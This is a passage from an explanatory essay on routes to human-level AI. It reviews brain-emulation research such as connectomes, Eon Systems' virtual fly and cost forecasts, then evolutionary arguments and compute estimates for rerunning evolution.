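| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | Reproduced firing in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Close to 0% | Ran at full scale with guessed wiring |

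John White and colleagues published the first connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986, after 15 years of work. Sceptics often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm. A large part of the reason is that its neural activity is hard to record, because the worm bends so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons. One of the best datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two frames per second, in 16-minute sessions.

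In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's connectome predicts where signals go. They used optogenetics to switch on genetically modified neurons in the head with light while filming the activity of the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often didn't flow as researchers had expected from the anatomy. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act on cells with which they share no synapse.

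The most complete working model of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The virtual worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, much as a real worm does. Removing the synapses spoiled its forward movement, so the movement depends on the simulated wiring.

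Zhao's team checked only five of BAAIWorm's neurons against direct electrical recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model covers a single behaviour and, like every other worm model, leaves out neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals.

More data would help. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its recent activity, without trying to copy the biology. With recordings of 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings of roughly 8,400 worms.

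A week-old zebrafish larva is nearly transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain from outside. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours, at roughly one frame per second, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Researchers then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. It would give modellers, for the first time, both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from the same individual.

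Research on the fish already provides some evidence that wiring can predict activity. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one larva, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady. They built a very simple model that set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses between the two neurons. The model correctly predicted how sensitive different groups of neurons were to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. This is an impressive result from one animal's wiring, but holding the eyes still is a simple task, and the model also relied on earlier studies of the neurons' transmitters.

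Liu and colleagues instead used recordings of activity and behaviour to build their model, simZFish. It controlled a swimming robot that held its place in moving water by sight alone.

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Schons estimates that the checking alone took about 33 person-years.

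The same year, Shiu and colleagues used the connectome to model the whole brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They estimated from the images which transmitter each neuron uses, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that, in real flies, respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. A similar test worked for grooming.

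The modellers did not specify which neurons were for feeding, so the wiring itself must carry a good deal of information about what circuits do. But most of the virtual brain was inactive during the test, and Schons points out that there was no flying, socialising or learning. Modellers also have little data for checking the rest of the brain, because the best single-cell recordings cover only about 1,500 of the fly's neurons.

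In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a dataset covering a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons for around two hours, then mapped the tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have so far checked the mapping of only a small fraction of the neurons. The project cost about $100 million and covers roughly 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Mouse neurons can extend several millimetres, so many of the connections run out of the block, and anyone who models it has to guess what signals come in from outside.

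Researchers have scanned a similar block of human brain and fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. In 2024, a team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China still simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours on 14,012 GPUs. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulated activity correlated moderately with Feng's real brain scans. The simulation was a serious test of the computing, but it was not an emulation because it lacked an accurate connectome.

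### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross claimed that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours (Futurism, 2026). Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

The virtual fly's brain was mostly Shiu's 2024 model, so its main wiring came from a real connectome. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the engineers connected it to a body. When virtual dust lands on the antennae or a leg touches sugar, the software activates the corresponding sensory neurons, then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons. Most of them are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain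 towards the body, and a real fly has more than 1,000 of these. Two of the chosen neurons control steering, another sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

Another group built the body, NeuroMechFly, which came with controllers trained to imitate how real flies walk. Eon used these controllers with slight changes. The brain model in effect sends the body commands such as "go forward" or "turn left", and the controllers work out how to move the six legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work in a real fly, and that Eon's model has none of them. Andregg said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) that this was because the connectome came from a fly whose body nobody had scanned. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The visual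 system's activity looks impressive in the video but had little influence on what the fly did.

According to the essay, the video would have looked much the same if the connectome had been replaced with a short script: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026) describes how her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the fly learned to walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus who did not take part, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body as Eon had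 done.

Brunton's method may differ slightly from Eon's. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. Either way, a body with trained controllers can walk convincingly even with the wrong brain model, so its walking is not evidence that the model is right.

A better test, based on a question from Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is whether a randomly connected connectome could produce the same behaviour. If a fly with shuffled wiring still groomed when dusty and ate when it found sugar, the real wiring would add nothing. The shuffled fly probably wouldn't do these things, because Shiu's 2024 model had already linked those sensations to the right neurons without a body. But Eon's account doesn't include this comparison, and Shiu's model most likely already had whatever the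 real wiring adds.

Shiu, head of engineering at Eon, accepted that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon Systems acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and adding those is not a matter of scale. The demonstration also started from a complete connectome, which nobody has for a mouse. Wissner-Gross was therefore wrong to argue that if a fly's brain can now control a body in simulation, the question for the mouse is "one of scale, not of kind".

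### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Long before Eon's video, Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked in a 2013 commentary what information researchers would need beyond the brain's synaptic connections, according to The Transmitter. Electron microscope images show where synapses are, but very little of their chemistry. They don't directly show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in the membrane. These help determine how strongly a neuron responds and how soon it can fire again, so two neurons with identical wiring can behave quite differently.

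Recordings help, but they may not be enough to show how strongly neurons are connected. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and A and B always fire together. Each time they do, C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts. The two synapses might contribute 5 millivolts each, or 9 and 1, or 15 and −5. All these possibilities fit the recordings perfectly. The difference shows only when A fires without B, which might not happen until the animal meets something new. An experimenter can find out sooner by silencing B and measuring C's voltage when A fires. This is why experiments like Randi's, which intervene in the brain, are so much more useful to modellers than the same amount of passive recording.

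Such experiments are hard to do on every neuron in a large brain, so modellers would like to infer as much as possible from the brain's structure. One encouraging result comes from Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that in one area of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse predicts its strength. Schons hopes that a machine learning system trained on brain tissue with known structure, chemistry and activity could learn to predict activity in tissue that nobody has recorded. He calls the idea speculative and says it might fail entirely. But he doesn't expect anyone to record a whole human brain for centuries, if ever, so his route to a human emulation depends on something like it.

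The rules by which synapses change with experience are probably the least known part. A connectome is a snapshot of a dead brain, so it may show roughly how strong a synapse was, but not what would have made it stronger. Under one well-studied rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. One synapse might always follow this rule, and another only when dopamine is present. If the two looked the same under the microscope, a modeller could easily give them the same rule. The emulation might then behave correctly at first and go wrong as it gained experience.

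To find the rules directly, researchers would need to follow the same synapses in a living animal while it learns, and do this for many kinds of synapse. Existing recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. Comparing the connectomes of different animals is a poor substitute because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex. This makes it hard to tell which differences come from learning. These limits may not matter much for studying how a fly starts to feed, but they matter a great deal for human-level AI.

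### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Checking the traced neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

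Schons himself thinks that about $100 million and five years could be enough. Nearly all of the difference comes from the checking, and he credits three techniques:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, which enlarges the tissue up to about 20 times in each direction. They can then see synapses with light microscopes, which are usually cheaper than electron microscopes, and can label particular proteins in colour.
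- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. If two fragments carry the same barcode, they belong to the same neuron, so software can match them even across a gap.
- **PATHFINDER.** Google Research released this AI system in 2025. It has learned from thousands of human-checked examples what real neurons look like, and it rejects implausible joins between fragments. Schons calculates that it makes checking 84 times faster.

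Faster checking alone would not bring the price down to $100 million. Dividing the Wellcome estimate for checking by 84 still leaves $83 million to $250 million, before any imaging costs. Schons therefore has to assume that checking becomes almost entirely automatic, or that barcodes make it unnecessary. Many experts he spoke to expect the problem to be solved soon, but no one has yet demonstrated a solution on a whole mouse brain. At $100 million, each neuron would cost about $1.40, while he puts the current price of checking a single rodent neuron at about $1,000.

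The $100 million figure also doesn't seem to cover everything needed for the first brain. Later in the same essay, Schons says that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and only later ones tens of millions. His 2025 guide estimates $150 million to $250 million for equipment and other initial costs, plus $30 million to $90 million for each brain. The first map would therefore cost $180 million to $340 million, which is still far below the Wellcome estimate. At the midpoints of both ranges, the average cost per brain would fall to $100 million only after five brains.

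Mapping a human brain would cost about a thousand times more again. Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and data storage. Physical size is also a difficulty. According to his guide, a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

### Forecasts for a human emulation

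Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, estimated when human brain emulation might arrive in a working paper, *Monte Carlo Model of Brain Emulation Development* (2014). His model drew random values for unknowns such as the level of detail an emulation needs and how fast computing would improve. In each run, emulation arrived once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all good enough. Across many runs, the median date was around 2060, and anything before 2030 looked very unlikely. The method is useful for showing how uncertainties combine, but the result is still an educated guess because the ranges Sandberg put in were largely guesses of the same kind.

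Some leaders of large projects have been more confident. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent brain, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain could be ready within ten years. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, and a partial model of a rat's brain that contained 4.2 million neurons, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

The most detailed current forecast is Schons's, from 2026. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates and budgets optimistic, and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse could take 10 years longer, he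 says, and a human 20 to 50 years longer, which would mean a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The forecast assumes that funders will pay for a large, coordinated effort, starting with around $100 million for the small animals, in a field that now consists mostly of scattered academic groups. It also assumes that checking will become automatic and that modellers will learn how to infer activity from structure. Prices also have to keep falling, because the budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation is less than Schons's own estimate of $100 billion for the human connectome alone. He expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain pieced together from many people's data, which would still be enough for Chalmers's argument.

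Schons thinks AI will greatly speed up some steps, as it already has with tracing neurons, but he doubts it will speed up the whole process as much. Someone still has to raise the animals, record from them and prepare their brains, and the chemistry can't be rushed. New findings could push the dates back, for example if modellers need hundreds of molecular labels to predict what a neuron will do.

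## The evolutionary argument: from natural selection to engineering

The evolutionary argument doesn't require anyone to map or copy a brain, so the difficulties with connectomes and recordings don't touch it. Chalmers gives it two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.
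3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The second premise relies on the advantage that intelligence and foresight give people over evolution.

Chalmers mentions several ways to resist the argument. Perhaps evolution needed help from a superintelligent being or some other nonmechanical process. Perhaps it needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In any of these cases, intelligence could have evolved in a way that engineers have no hope of matching.

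Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to make it clearer what the critics are denying. The first premise is now that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously, and the second is that if it did, we can produce human-level AI before long. Someone who thinks God intervened can now accept the second premise and reject the first. So can someone who thinks our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, because Chalmers counts that much luck as a miracle.

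The extra words make the second premise more plausible but the first harder to establish. Fossils and genomes show that humans evolved, but not how lucky our ancestors were. The objection from complexity also remains, since a history can be entirely mechanical and still be too complicated for anyone to reproduce.

### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom break the reasoning into smaller steps, which they call the argument from problem difficulty:

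1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If producing human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

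A result is non-hard if evolution reaches it without extraordinary luck on a planet with life. The argument uses evolution as a gauge of how difficult the problem is. Of all the programs that a practical computer could run, some would be as intelligent as a person. If a blind search found a design of that kind without much luck, then such designs can't be hopelessly rare, or else a path of small improvements must lead to them. Either would be good news for engineers. (Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a version in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, but this one leaves the method open.)

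The first step is secure. The second is doubtful, because our own evolution might have been a fluke, but I will assume it for now. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the fourth. Unlike Chalmers, they make no exception for defeaters, so a lasting worldwide ban on AI research would make their conclusion false but not his.

The third and last step goes from evolution to engineers. "Non-hard" means only that evolution across a whole planet is likely to produce intelligence within a few billion years. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum, a computer scientist, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one random design in 10^20 is intelligent. A random search with as many tries as there have been creatures would then succeed at least ten billion times. An engineer who tested a million random designs every second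 would need about three million years to succeed once. To finish in 30 years, the engineer would have to search 100,000 times more efficiently.

Natural selection isn't a random search, because it builds on earlier successes, and Baum's point was that evolution can't have relied on brute force. Engineers don't search at random either. But the example shows that the third step depends on the assumption that engineers search well enough to make up for having far fewer tries.

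### Engineers compared with natural selection

One of the large advantages engineers have over natural selection is foresight. Natural selection tends to spread a change only if it helps the organisms that already have it, while an engineer can put up with a worse machine for a year because it will lead to a better one. For example, Moravec (1978) points out in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that an octopus has no blind spot, because its optic nerve connects to the back of the retina. In our eyes, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, where we see nothing. Turning the retina round would probably take many changes that are useless or harmful on their own, so natural selection is unlikely to do it.

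Engineers can copy one another's designs, but vertebrates can't copy the octopus's retina. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) observe in *Why animals can outrun robots* that an adaptation that makes cockroaches run better does nothing for cheetahs, whereas roboticists can easily transfer an advance from one robot to another. Roboticists can also collect experience from many real and simulated robots at once and share the data with all of them.

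Engineers can also aim directly for intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom note that it can require more energy and slow an animal's development, and that where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other.

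Engineers also start with materials and power that already work. They can plug a computer into the mains, so they don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the evolution of those molecules and others like them may have taken up a large part of the selection in Earth's history. Finally, engineers have finished brains to examine, even if they never try to copy one exactly.

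Natural selection had advantages of its own, above all the number of trials. Burden and colleagues estimate that there have been between 1,000 and 10 million times as many generations of animals as of robots, and perhaps 10^18 times as many individual insects. These animals also lived in a physically realistic world, with weather, food and predators, that nobody had to provide. Engineers have to simulate a world, which takes computing power, or test robots in the real one, where trials can't be sped up. Natural selection also had no deadline, and it could continue even if a lineage went 100 million years without getting any cleverer.

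Moravec says evolution and engineering both cope with large designs by building in stages. A design with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion possible versions, but a designer who can settle the choices in six groups of five has only 32 versions of each group to try, or 192 in all. Moravec accepts that the result will usually be less efficient than the best possible design. He says evolution worked up from proteins to cells, organs and animals, much as engineers assemble a machine from parts. However, building in stages reduces the number of versions to try only if each group can be judged separately, which isn't always possible.

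### How much optimism the argument needs

These advantages can't be measured in a common unit, so someone has to judge whether engineers' foresight makes up for their shortage of trials. The fact that humans evolved doesn't help with that judgement. Shulman and Bostrom therefore warn that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They treat this optimism as an essential premise that people should state openly, because otherwise the argument risks assuming its conclusion.

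They also warn against too much optimism. If AI researchers are good enough at finding clever new tricks, they will solve the problem before long even if it was extremely difficult for evolution, and the evolutionary argument is then unnecessary.

Made-up numbers illustrate how narrow the useful range is. Suppose you think intelligence is equally likely to be hard or non-hard for evolution to produce, and then you learn that it is non-hard.

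| Your view of engineers | Chance they succeed if non-hard for evolution | Chance they succeed if hard for evolution | Your estimate before learning | Your estimate after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Very pessimistic | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| In between | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Evolution makes a difference only in the last row, because the argument helps only people who think that problems that are hard for evolution tend to be hard for engineers as well. Being moderate is not enough, since someone who gave engineers a 50% chance in both cases would also learn nothing.

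One source of evidence about engineers is the history of AI, which was discouraging in 2010. Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. Many of those predictions had not seemed unreasonable at the time, so he thought new ones called for more caution.

AI's record since then is far better, and it is the kind of outside support Shulman and Bostrom ask for. But the evolutionary argument adds less the more convincing that record is on its own.

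Another way to test the third step is to see whether engineers have managed to produce other things that evolution has produced.

### Flight

Moravec's example was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. He says people had far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. He concluded from cases like this that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. In his 1976 essay he expected people to match natural intelligence "in short order". In the 1978 version he said only that this should take about as long as other technological achievements, though he still thought machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

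Flight supports the rule, but it is very weak evidence about timing. Birds were as good a proof that flight was possible around 1500, when Leonardo da Vinci was drawing flying machines, as they were in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew. In 1500, it would have been right to predict human flight "within centuries" but badly wrong to predict it "within decades", and in ancient Rome both predictions would have been wrong.

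Moravec thought that AI had lacked computing power. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He believed that AI researchers were like aircraft designers without an adequate engine, and that much of their cleverness was going into making up for slow computers.

Aircraft builders also needed a way to control their machines. In a dialogue in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a sceptic about flying machines raises two mysteries: how birds soar long distances without flapping, and how they steer without crashing. Soaring turned out not to matter much, because an aeroplane with an engine doesn't need to soar. But the Wright brothers had to work out how to steer, and they did it by twisting the aircraft's wings, partly after watching how birds twist theirs. So engineers can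 leave some of what evolution produced unexplained, but it may be hard to tell in advance which parts.

Whether engineers have caught up with birds depends on what one measures. People have easily surpassed them in speed, height and the weight they can carry, but efficiency is another matter. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared two animals and ten machines on two measures. One multiplies the flyer's mass by the distance it covers on each joule of energy, which gives credit for moving a heavy body. The other counts distance alone. These are some of the results:

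| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

AI Impacts' original comparison, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, left out the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft. Without it, animals came first on both measures, and the albatross was roughly two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won". It added that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

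When AI Impacts added the Zephyr in 2022, engineers took the lead on the first measure. In the table, the Zephyr is about 50 times as efficient as the albatross, but this figure can't include all the energy that the aircraft uses. In steady, level flight, the energy an aircraft needs for each metre depends on its drag, and a score of 111.7 would mean that the Zephyr's drag was less than a thousandth of its weight. For the best gliders, drag is about a seventieth of weight. AI Impacts almost certainly did not count the solar energy that the Zephyr collects as it flies. It did not count the energy that albatrosses and butterflies get from the wind either, so it treated them all the same way, but the Zephyr's lead is due more to uncounted sunlight than to efficient flight.

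AI Impacts calls all this weak evidence, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized purely for these two measures. Still, the Wright Flyer flew despite being only about a fiftieth as efficient as an albatross. The first human-level AI might likewise use far more energy than a brain and still meet Chalmers's definition, which depends only on what a system can do.

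### Running

Running has been compared much more thoroughly. Burden and colleagues reviewed measurements of animals and legged robots and concluded that animals were better in all three respects they considered: how far they can go, how nimbly they move, and how well they cope with damage or rough ground. The best case for the robots was Ranger, which walked 65 kilometres on a single battery charge and used half as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as a person would. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it.

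The researchers also divided runners into five subsystems (power, frame, actuation, sensing and control) and found, more surprisingly, that with few exceptions the engineered versions were as good as the biological ones or better. Carbon fibre is about ten times as strong as bone for its density. Electric motors can deliver at least ten times as much power as muscle of the same weight. Signals take at least 1,000 times longer to travel along nerves than along a network cable, even after allowing for how quickly the runner's legs move. But fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a battery. Animals also have far more touch and stretch sensors than robots, and far more neurons than robots have artificial ones.

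Burden and colleagues doubt that these advantages explain most of the gap. They imagine a cyborg built from the best parts of animals and robots, with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors, perfect information and nearly unlimited computing. They suspect that engineers could not make it run with an animal's agility and robustness, even in a simulation. If this untested judgement is right, engineers lack an understanding of how to combine the parts. A better motor may need a heavier battery, and feedback between parts can change how the whole machine moves in ways that no one could have predicted from the parts alone. There are also too many combinations to try them all. In Moravec's terms, the designer can't settle the groups of choices separately, so building in stages does little to reduce the work.

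In CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024), Kaushik Jayaram, one of the researchers, called the result "kind of upsetting" for an engineer. He said that after 200 years of intense engineering, people have sent spacecraft to the Moon and Mars but still have no robots that move significantly better than animals in natural environments.

The comparison dates from April 2024, and some of the gaps may have narrowed since. The researchers expected legged robots to outrun animals someday, and thought that robots had improved much faster than animals ever did, given how few robots there have been. So running doesn't refute the third step, but it shows that engineers can be ahead on most components of an ability and still behind on the ability itself. The same could be true of intelligence, where software has long been better than people at many separate tasks.

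### Cells and self-reproducing machines

The robots in that comparison also had an easier task than the animals. An animal has to grow from a single cell, repair its own body and carry all the machinery it needs to reproduce. Weeds can live in the wild, find their own energy and materials, repair themselves and reproduce, but no one has built a machine that can do all of this. Researchers have made robots that assemble copies of themselves, but only from ready-made modules that someone supplies.

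According to the second half of Moravec's rule, we shouldn't expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for our technology to build. If "our technology" means what people can build today, any bacterium is a counterexample, because no one has built a living cell from raw chemicals. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized a complete bacterial genome, but they had to put it into an existing cell to get it to work.

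These cases are weaker evidence against the claim that engineers will succeed eventually. Biologists have understood how DNA works for only about 70 years, so most of the time allowed by "within centuries" is still left. Engineers have also had little reason to make robots reproduce, since factories can make them. Chalmers could call that a motivational defeater. A living cell is a better test, because many scientists want to build one.

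Cells also give us reason to doubt that what is hard for evolution is hard for engineers. Cells were reproducing more than three billion years before anything had a human brain, and engineers still can't build a cell. No animal is good at reliable arithmetic with long numbers, but it was one of the first things people got machines to do. If the two kinds of difficulty matched closely, engineers would have built working cells long before calculators. Some weaker connection may remain, since an ability that evolved is at least physically possible and has at least one workable design. But if the connection is weak, learning that intelligence was non-hard for evolution should raise estimates of engineers' chances by less than the 30 percentage points in the example above.

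Nobody has checked this across a wide range of abilities. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to do so, listing 32 candidate problems that include pumping blood, sticking to surfaces and extracting energy from sunlight. The plan was to measure, for each problem, how long engineers took to get from half of evolution's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it, and how closely their first equally good designs resembled the natural ones. The results would be very useful evidence for the third step, but the project is unfinished and has no overall results. Until then, people will tend to argue from the examples they remember, and they are more likely to remember flight than the liver, which engineers have not managed to replace.

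### Why Chalmers gave the argument a secondary role

Worries about luck and complexity led Chalmers to put the emulation argument first. Plotnitsky had raised the complexity objection against both arguments, but Chalmers found it trickier to answer for evolution than for the brain, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution must involve far more complexity than the brain it produced.

Chalmers answered that nobody has to reproduce evolutionary history. Engineers need only a process that is similar in the relevant ways and produces an intelligent system, perhaps by a quite different route. The remaining worry is that any such process might need more complexity than people can create within centuries. Chalmers had no conclusive argument against this, but he said he would be surprised if it were true and pointed out that artificial evolution had already produced some strong results after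 only a few decades.

This reply is mostly about evolving programs on computers, where the worry about complexity is strongest. The worry is weaker against the argument from problem difficulty, which allows engineers to use any method, just as the Wright brothers didn't have to repeat the evolution of birds. Luck is a more serious problem for that argument, because if intelligence was extremely hard for evolution to produce, the second step fails and leaves the third without support.

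The need for outside evidence about engineers would have been a good reason for the change, but Chalmers did not give it. The emulation argument also needs such evidence, but with emulation engineers at least have a definite thing to copy and a way to measure how close they are. The advantage of the evolutionary argument is that it does not depend on neuroscience. If a working emulation turned out to need so much molecular detail that it was many centuries away, we would still have some reason to expect human-level AI sooner, from a design as different from a brain as a 747 is from an albatross.

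## Repeating evolution on computers: how much computation it would take

The argument from problem difficulty works only if engineers are clever enough to make up for having far fewer trials than nature had. Shulman and Bostrom also set out a version that relies less on cleverness, the argument from evolutionary algorithms. If engineers could run artificial evolution on the scale of natural evolution, they could breed programs until an intelligent one appeared, without understanding how it worked.

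This version of the argument keeps the first two steps, that humans evolved and that producing human intelligence is therefore non-hard for evolution. The third step is now that, before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much evolutionary search as it took to produce us. If so, we will be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence. The new step replaces a judgement about engineers' talent with a claim about computing power, which people can at least try to check with arithmetic.

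### Counting neurons

Artificial evolution usually uses most of its computing power to test candidates. Testing for intelligence plausibly requires letting each candidate's brain develop, learn and think, so Shulman and Bostrom count the neurons to be simulated rather than the animals.

The estimate starts with about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This figure is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying it by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

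Shulman and Bostrom allow for a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, and suppose that engineers want the result in one year. The simulation must then run a billion times faster than real time, so each second of computing must simulate 10^34 neuron-seconds (10^25 neurons for 10^9 seconds each).

The last input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. The cheapest models lump neurons together and cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the extremely simple neuron described earlier. The most expensive divide each neuron into many compartments and cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more than an electrically realistic one. Multiplying the inputs gives these results:

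| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons lumped together | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top matches their inputs, but the bottom is 1,000 times too low. They may have started from 10^34 and divided by 1,000 for the models that need the least computation, forgetting that the simple neuron they were discounting from takes 1,000 FLOP/s, not 1.

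The error doesn't weaken their conclusion. They note that ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and say that even a century of such progress would not close the gap between the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s and what rerunning evolution needs. But with their published low figure, the gap is 15 orders of magnitude, which a century would just about close. It would take about 120 years with the corrected figure and nearly 190 with the high one.

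Either date would still fall "within centuries", as Chalmers requires, if computers kept improving at that pace until then, but there are physical reasons to think they can't.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from human-level AI, but the two are close enough for a rough comparison. She based her estimates on several "anchors", biological quantities that might be close to the answer. Most of them start from a single brain, lifetime or genome, but the evolution anchor covers all the computation done by animal brains since the first neurons.

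Cotra thought the typical animal in evolutionary history was tiny, so she based her estimate on nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, or several hundred million years. Multiplying these numbers gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the 3 × 10^41 in the top row of the table, but the agreement is partly luck. Shulman and Bostrom count about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra, but their least demanding model uses about a thirtieth as much computation per neuron. If they had used the extremely simple neuron model instead, their total would be 3,000 times hers.

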